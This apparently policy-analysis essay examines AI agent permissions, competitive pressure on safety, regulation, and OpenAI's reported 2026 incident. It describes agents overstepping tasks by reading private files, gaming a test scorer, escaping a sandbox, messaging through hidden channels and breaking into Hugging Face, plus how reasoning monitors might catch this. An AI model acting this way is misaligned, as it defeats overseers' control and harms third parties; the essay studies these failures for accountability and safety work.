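Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden actions possible to see what agents would do without a barrier, and they didn't compare permission designs. Their study is therefore good evidence that obedience alone is insufficient, but only indirect evidence that limits work. Some of the breaches do look easy to block. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside that workspace and read a private finance file. Software that confined the agent to its workspace would have prevented this.

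Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. But the user in these runs was another AI model instructed to refuse any proposal that went beyond the task, and real people are more accommodating.

### What people do with approval requests

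Meta's executives worry that people approve frequent requests by reflex. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people catch overreach when an agent asks for their approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

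One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, for sending or publishing information, for deleting things and for reading private data.

| Permission design in Yan's study | Approval requests per person | Overreach requests that people approved | Overreach blocked in total |
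|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Even the most careful group let through two in five of the actions it should have questioned. People who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or roughly eight seconds each. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

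The group with 18 requests approved the least overreach, although simple fatigue should have led it to approve the most. The rule-setting group's 67% is partly due to selection, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those requests, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But that group also blocked the least overreach in total, even counting the automatic refusals. Yan did not measure whether people approved more as the day went on, and a session of about 11 minutes provides little evidence of how people behave after months with an agent.

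Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but harmless. People who approved a lounge pass may have wanted one, and it is easier to approve a purchase when the money is imaginary. Approvals to read private messages are harder to explain in these ways, and between 35% and 74% of the people who saw that request approved it, depending on the group.

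The most useful result for the security engineers' case is that firm limits worked, but participants rarely chose them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, while participants approved two thirds of the overreach actions that "ask" rules sent to them. This is a reason for companies to set narrow limits by default rather than leave the job to their users.

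Limits also need reliable software. Yan separately tested a system in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules could apply to them. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The participants' rules had worked perfectly because a researcher had checked the categories beforehand.

### What narrow access costs

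One objection to limiting access is that people want an agent because it can reach their things. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* calls a personal agent without access to a calendar or a credit card "little more than a glorified chatbot". The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) reports that Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, thinks the same access that makes agents productive can also endanger their users.

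This is true of a calendar, but less true of many of the permissions in the cases above. Yue's agent could have suggested deletions just as well without permission to delete, and PocketOS gained nothing from a domain token that could erase its database. In such cases, least privilege takes away almost nothing the user needs. Limiting access does make an agent less useful when it is supposed to notice things unprompted, because nobody can say in advance which message will matter. An agent that can't read notifications would never have reminded Meta's employee to answer her sister, a reminder some users would welcome.

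Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by limiting how quickly an action becomes final. An agent could put unwanted mail in a folder for 30 days instead of deleting it, or hold a message for ten minutes before sending it. The owner gets time to notice a mistake, and the agent remains nearly as useful because few people need an email deleted immediately. These delays don't protect privacy, so access to private data needs tighter limits from the start.

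Narrow permissions also take work to design and explain. Services have to offer them, which Railway did not, and set-up screens have to describe them in words that people understand. The resulting agent may ask more questions and do less on the first day than a competitor's. Instinct says its user base has been growing by about 10% a day, and a company with a rival growing that fast has a strong incentive to ask for broad access during set-up and narrow it later.

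## The case for rules that bind every company

A company that limits what its agent can access may lose customers to one that asks for full access during set-up. A company that delays its release for safety checks runs the same risk if customers can't tell its product from a careless competitor's. Supporters of binding rules conclude that voluntary restraint will weaken even if executives are sincere, because each has to worry about what the others will do.

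### Why two sensible companies might both skip the checks

Suppose two companies are about to release agents, and each can either spend a month checking its agent or skip the checks. The table gives invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the company.

| | Company B checks | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company A checks | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| Company A skips | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

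If B checks, A gets 12 by skipping and 10 by checking. If B skips, A gets 8 by skipping and 6 by checking. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B, so both skip and get 8. Both would have got 10 if they had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A rule can change the result if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the 2 points a company gains by skipping safety checks. If A were certain to be fined 3 points for skipping, it would get 9 when B checks, less than the 10 it gets by checking. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points to have the same effect.

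Companies might also keep up safety checks without a regulator. Because they release products repeatedly, each could keep checking for as long as the other does. A company that skipped its checks would gain 2 points once and then lose 2 on every later release. That would leave it worse off unless it cares less than half as much about each release as about the one before. However, this works only if each company can see whether the other did its checks.

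Many people in the industry think they are in this position. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to slow down yet. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him as saying that they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. These statements are good evidence of what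 staff believe, but not of how much a company would lose by being careful.

### A model of a larger race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

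A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a slightly lower safety level improves its chance of winning but adds danger in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

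or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. Knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely. In the two-team race with *e* equal to 1, it raises the chance from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take fewer precautions.

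The result depends on the strong assumptions that only one team wins, precautions always slow a team down, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team. Armstrong and colleagues were modelling a race to a transformative technology. Consumer agents fit the model less well because several companies can sell them at once, and a company whose agent leaks messages may lose customers to its rivals.

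The temptation may be stronger in practice, though, than in the model, where a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as everyone else. A company whose agent reads too many private messages may suffer nothing if nobody notices.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety commitments both take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

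Those conditions mean the clause does more than let OpenAI copy the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". In May 2026 OpenAI said it would keep using and developing the framework. By August it was revising the document, so the clause may be changed or removed.

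Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a larger change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

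Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in its announcement. It said it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security standards that no company could meet without help from national security agencies.

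Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. It makes no such promise if a competitor is close behind and careless, as in the payoff table. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

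An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to temptation later. Critics can fairly reply that the old pledge was meant to bind the company in the same way. But a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and Anthropic at least announced the change before it had to choose between keeping the pledge and breaking it.

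### The argument over a slowdown

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the whole industry should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

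Mark Zuckerberg disagreed three days later, writing that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so companies already have a strong incentive to make agents that do what users ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, also reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks a company should pause if it finds that a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". CBS News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised President Trump on AI, said companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic".

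In terms of the payoff table, Zuckerberg is saying that a company that skips checks loses more than 2 points from lawsuits and departing customers. This is plausible for faults that people can see. Users will leave an agent that buys the wrong things, but they can't punish a company for a permission they don't know about.

Liability has a similar weakness. Thomas (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Meta had agreed weeks earlier, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The settlement shows that liability can be expensive, but it came more than a decade after both products launched. Muse's terms also hold users responsible for what the agent does, which may make it harder to hold Meta liable.

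Zuckerberg's best evidence was Muse, which Meta held back from April to September to improve its security. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later in September. No rule specifically required either decision, so companies sometimes delay releases despite competition. Muse then went to the top of the download charts, which suggests that the delay hurt Meta less than the racing argument would lead us to expect. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell while it withheld the newer model. And even after its delay, Meta released Muse with access to Android notifications that at least some users had not understood, so a company can sincerely delay a product to fix the faults it knows about and still miss others.

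In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this "race to the top" is a powerful force, but he now also wants legislation covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of progress.

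Some critics distrust Amodei as an advocate for such rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory independent testing, so the requirement would protect them from smaller rivals.

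Coordination among companies also raises a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wants the government to consider waivers, but Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. A law that requires every company to run a check avoids this problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

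A voluntary pledge is a less reliable way to avoid this problem than a rule that binds every company, and it is harder to enforce. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained that the AI pledge Trump promoted had no penalties or timeline, and said that Zuckerberg had drafted it.

Opponents of regulation also worry that American rules would help Chinese competitors. This is a serious objection to limits on research, which China could ignore, but a weaker one to rules about consumer agents, because a country can apply those to every company that sells agents in its market, including foreign ones.

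### What existing laws would do about a permission

Muse's default access to Android notifications is a useful test of current laws. It involved no catastrophe and perhaps no misbehaviour by the model.

| Law | Main relevant duties | Would it reach this permission? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents | Almost certainly not |
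| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, due to begin in January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models and report serious incidents | Probably not |
| European and British data protection law | Use only the personal data that a purpose requires, including by default | Probably |
| California's consumer privacy law | Keep the collection and use of personal data necessary and proportionate | Possibly |
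| US consumer protection law | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly, if Meta misled users |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about disasters, and neither addresses whether an assistant needs a particular permission. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes the commitments in a framework more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

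A company might still record an access mistake in its own reporting system. OpenAI says its response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report, and that it accepts warnings from employees, users and the press. The company would then investigate, but might not have to tell anyone outside.

Parts of the two state laws also apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, though start-ups dispute that this exemption spares them the burden. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks, which come mostly from expensive models. It makes less sense for access to customers' data, since a small start-up such as Instinct can read as much of a customer's mail as Meta can.

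The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its rules on general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection. A large leak of messages through an agent might therefore qualify, but a permission that had not yet led to a breach probably would not.

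Data protection law addresses the problem much more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British equivalent require companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and to make that the default. This is nearly the rule of least privilege applied to personal data. Meta could answer that Muse needs notifications for reminders, but a regulator could ask why it needs every app's notifications, and why users who never asked for reminders should share any notifications.

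These laws also require a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, which probably includes having an agent read private messages. Someone at the company therefore has to review that use before launch, although the company's own staff might do it badly. A user's consent also doesn't cover the people who write to them. The Meta employee could not consent for her sister, so Meta would need another legal basis for using the sister's message.

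The United States has no general federal privacy law like Europe's. California's privacy law has a similar test of necessity, but elsewhere much depends on state consumer protection laws, such as those Montana's attorney general is using to investigate Muse. These laws can lead to real penalties, but usually only after people have used the product. Amodei's proposed legislation would not fill the gap, because it focuses on how capable models are and how fast they improve, so an old, weak model with permission to read someone's messages would pass.

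### Who investigates when something goes wrong

A rule is hard to enforce if only the company knows what happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal in which companies would log every incident where an agent acted against its developers' or users' intentions, and outside researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

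METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report published in May, using internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wants investigators to find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

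Investigators would need access to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to work with METR on an outside assessment of how its models behaved in the July incident.

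METR's questions are mostly about why a model misbehaved, but a company can give a model the wrong access even if the model behaves perfectly. Anyone investigating Muse's access to notifications would need to ask who added the permission, who reviewed it and whether anyone objected. The Columbia investigators studied the foam, but they also asked similar questions about NASA's managers. Some of the records METR wants would also help investigators understand Muse's other failures, such as the unexplained bank balances.

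## Whether release pressure caused the OpenAI failures

METR made its proposal after an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of its staff noticed early signs of trouble in late May.

People disagree about why nobody stopped the tests in time. Some blame the race to release models. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* argues that OpenAI's "incredibly reckless decisions" make sense only if one knows the company had fallen behind Anthropic. Others blame design flaws and inattention, which could also have occurred at a slower company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its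 own models’ cyber skills*. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the break-in.

Khlaaf's explanation could support either side, since a company may neglect basic engineering to save time or because nobody there thinks it matters. If release pressure was the cause, a later deadline would have led someone to watch the tests more closely or stop them. Otherwise, the same people would have missed the same signs even with another month.

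### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these limits, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that about 700 agents took part, mostly to try to fool the software that scored their test.

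Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended.

These were test systems, not consumer products. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data and most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, played a smaller part. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions around the model, the tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The break-in is therefore poor evidence of what a dot would do with someone's mailbox, but much better evidence of how OpenAI handles warnings, which it also has to do for its consumer agents.

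### What OpenAI noticed before and after the break-in

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response still did not know about the message board on 5 July |
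| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weakness they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

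Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting onto the open internet. OpenAI has not explained whom that team told or what it recommended.

The decision to let the run continue on 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight. The responders had traced the alert to a test of hacking, so some activity that looked like hacking was to be expected. But they had also found that agents were using a message board to move around the network, which was not part of the test. Stopping the run that day would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

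On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a software break-in. They repaired the software, and rebuilding it happened to wipe the message board. That was a competent response to a security flaw, but it didn't address the agents' habit of looking for ways around their limits. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were on the internet again.

OpenAI may have had another warning in June. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found agents had been leaving one another messages on a German wiki, and that this stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the messages and shut the agents down. If they are right, someone at OpenAI dealt with the immediate problem, but the company still missed the wider one.

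OpenAI also had software that might have caught the agents sooner. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitoring program checks this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic for the monitors OpenAI had at the time, which might have taken longer to detect the agents, because the company improved them after the incident using what it learned.

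OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of the incident on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter public account, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

### The employees who asked about monitoring

A month later, a New York Times report gave the first direct evidence that deadlines had played a part. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the story as run by The Straits Times, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out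 on time.

The sourcing is good but incomplete. The reporters saw messages in which the employees set out their concerns. It is less clear from the full text, carried by DT Next, whether they also saw the executives' reply in writing or heard about it from the employees. The article does not name those executives. The claim that OpenAI added no further protections comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

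Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. He did not dispute the exchange with the executives in his quoted remarks.

If the account is accurate, it matters a great deal, because the employees were worried about the kind of gap that let the agents go unnoticed. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on the tests. Staff asked for better monitoring of tests and were told there was no time. These facts may be unrelated, because the employees wrote months earlier, perhaps about different tests, and the model that did most of the damage had no release date to meet.

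The executives' reported answer also shows how requiring tests before release can itself create pressure. OpenAI uses hacking tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it cannot release the model until the tests are finished. A late test delays the launch, which gives managers a reason to rush the testing.

### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

Complaints about hurried testing at OpenAI are at least two years old. An unnamed company representative acknowledged to the Washington Post that OpenAI compressed its safety review of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. The Verge quotes that person as saying it was "just not the best way to do it", while a spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners".

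In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its latest models, when they had previously had months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can reduce weeks of a team's work to an afternoon, but it helps less with the unexpected problems that such tests miss.

The turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders may also have affected testing. That same month, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. He had held the job for less than a year, having taken over after OpenAI moved his predecessor to other work. A new leader needs time to learn which odd results are worth pursuing, so turnover can make a team less attentive even when it has plenty of time.

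The available reporting for 2026 covers the pace of testing better than the number of days each model got. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once, and that they move so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. They also said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

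The release calendar is also a rough guide to how long OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra, but work on the two models may have overlapped, so the gap doesn't show how long it tested 6.2. Still, with a new version planned every month or two, testers have little time to follow up a strange result before the next version arrives.

### How much of the blame belongs to haste

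Of OpenAI's failures, the lack of monitoring is the one haste most plausibly contributed to. Extending the monitors to every test takes engineers and computing power. OpenAI found both after the break-in, when it moved staff to safety work and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it said came at "significant cost and delays" to its research. Precautions therefore competed with speed, and before July the executives had an incentive to put them off.

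The executives' answer is less convincing as evidence because deadlines are not the only reason to refuse such a request. A manager who thinks a risk is remote may also say there is no time, because that is more polite than telling employees their worries are unfounded. According to The Decoder, OpenAI ran the models without their usual safeguards because it assumed they would stay inside the sandbox. Executives who believed this might have refused the extra monitoring even if no launch was planned.

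Release dates seem much less likely to have caused the poor escalation. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in, which is a long time at OpenAI's pace. One team had already seen the message board in May, but it needed to tell the people who were handling the incident in July, and the company needed a rule about who had to act. A person on call could have stopped the test on 27 June in minutes. OpenAI has since written rules for stopping a run. Schedule pressure might still have made staff reluctant to interrupt a test, but nobody has reported that it did.

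The restart on 7 July looks hasty because it came two days after staff discovered that an intruder had controlled an important internal service. But the research model was not waiting for a launch. If staff were hurrying because of that model, they probably wanted to get on with research, and moving a product's release date would not have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests, so a more commercial motive remains possible.

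Some of the software flaws that the agents used were unknown to the software's makers, so a slower company would have had them too. The Decoder reports that an employee told TIME it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Unknown flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. A company that expects such flaws has more reason to watch what happens when one barrier fails, which is roughly Khlaaf's complaint.

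Training also contributed to the failures. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its models for completing tasks by improper means, such as copying an answer they were supposed to work out, and that this behaviour increased during training. The hacking test gave the models strong reasons to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already suspected that some tasks were impossible.

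More time might have helped, but only if someone had used it to check the tasks. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, blamed "sloppy model training practices" and bad security in comments to the Times. Rushing can cause sloppy practices, but they can also continue after the time pressure ends.

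OpenAI was slow to respond to some warnings that had nothing to do with a launch. In July the security company Hacktron told it about a way into its internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle, who had found the flaw in Muse's Mac app, told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' chat logs. He told the Times that his report languished until he contacted people he knew at the company. Neither report required OpenAI to postpone a model, so a habit of discounting bad news seems a better explanation than deadline pressure.

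OpenAI paused some of its work in August and tightened its safeguards, but in late September it disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet. Muse also had faults, even though Meta had held it back for months. Both companies were still under commercial pressure during their delays, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the middle of this period. Still, the two cases suggest that more time alone would not have been enough.

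It is hard to tell from other companies' failures whether release pressure caused OpenAI's. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. These companies are racing one another, as Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes, but they are also testing a new kind of system that nobody knows how to contain reliably. Either the race or the difficulty of containment could have caused these incidents. A comparison with a capable developer under no pressure to release anything would be more useful, but there may be no such company.

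Release pressure was probably one cause of OpenAI's failure to monitor its tests, if the Times reported the executives' answer correctly. The evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause of the break-in. Staff noticed the agents' behaviour at least twice before 5 July without any special monitoring, so a longer schedule would have helped only if it had changed how they responded.

Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, gave the Times a broader version of the argument that haste caused the failures, and most of these objections do not defeat it. He said OpenAI's security was what he would expect of a laboratory that had grown at a "blistering pace" for four years and cared more about beating competitors than about securing its systems. On his account, the damage came from years of putting growth first, which left the company without the habits and staff to deal with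 a warning, a problem that postponing one model would not fix.

### Which records could settle the question

OpenAI has published details of what its agents did, but much less about what its managers were thinking. In August, it said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests.

The outside investigators could not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini noted. That period starts on the day testing resumed and leaves out the sighting in May, the alert of 27 June, the response of 5 July and the employees' emails.

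The dates of the emails and the executives' full reply would show whether the employees had asked for monitoring of the tests that later went wrong. OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-5.6 would show whether those tests were delaying a launch.

The on-call staff's notes from 27 June could be even more useful, because people rarely write such notes with a future dispute in mind. If the staff mentioned a deadline, the case that haste contributed to the failures becomes much stronger. If they wrote only that the activity was normal for a hacking test, misjudgment is the better explanation. Investigators would also want to know whether a deadline influenced the restart on 7 July, who approved it and whether that person had heard about the message board. They would also need any earlier discussion of why the monitors did not cover these tests, since the reason might have been a launch date, the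 cost of computing or an oversight.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) gave the company until 24 September to list earlier incidents, say when it had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the break-in, and say whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations. The answers about the committee would help show whether the people who could delay a release had the information they needed to use that power.

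Witnesses may be harder to find because, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in and that Korbak was METR's main technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three called that explanation a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

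According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed he lost his job because of these warnings. OpenAI denied this. Korbak feared that the reasoning of newer models was becoming harder to read, whereas the employees warned in their emails that nobody was properly watching the tests.

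The dismissals came months after the break-in, so they can't help explain it. But the three also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, investigators will have to rely more on what OpenAI's staff wrote down at the time.

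## Which company checks would catch an access mistake

At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs but were not required to act on them. An access mistake should be easier to catch, because somebody can read the permission in the software before anyone uses the agent.

For example, seven checks might have caught Muse's default access to Android notifications or limited the harm: a written list of permissions, a review of every change to that list, a test of what the agent can read, a test of what users think they granted, a staged rollout, triage of employees' reports, and a rule for switching access off. It is unclear which of these Meta applied to this permission. The times given for each check are rough estimates.

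### Why trial use is weak on its own

Meta's employees found the problem by using Muse, so it is tempting to conclude that a company just needs plenty of testers. But suppose one tester in 1,000 both notices a fault and reports it. Each tester then has a 0.999 chance of reporting nothing, and for *n* testers who act independently:

*Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ*

With 300 testers the chance is about 26%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

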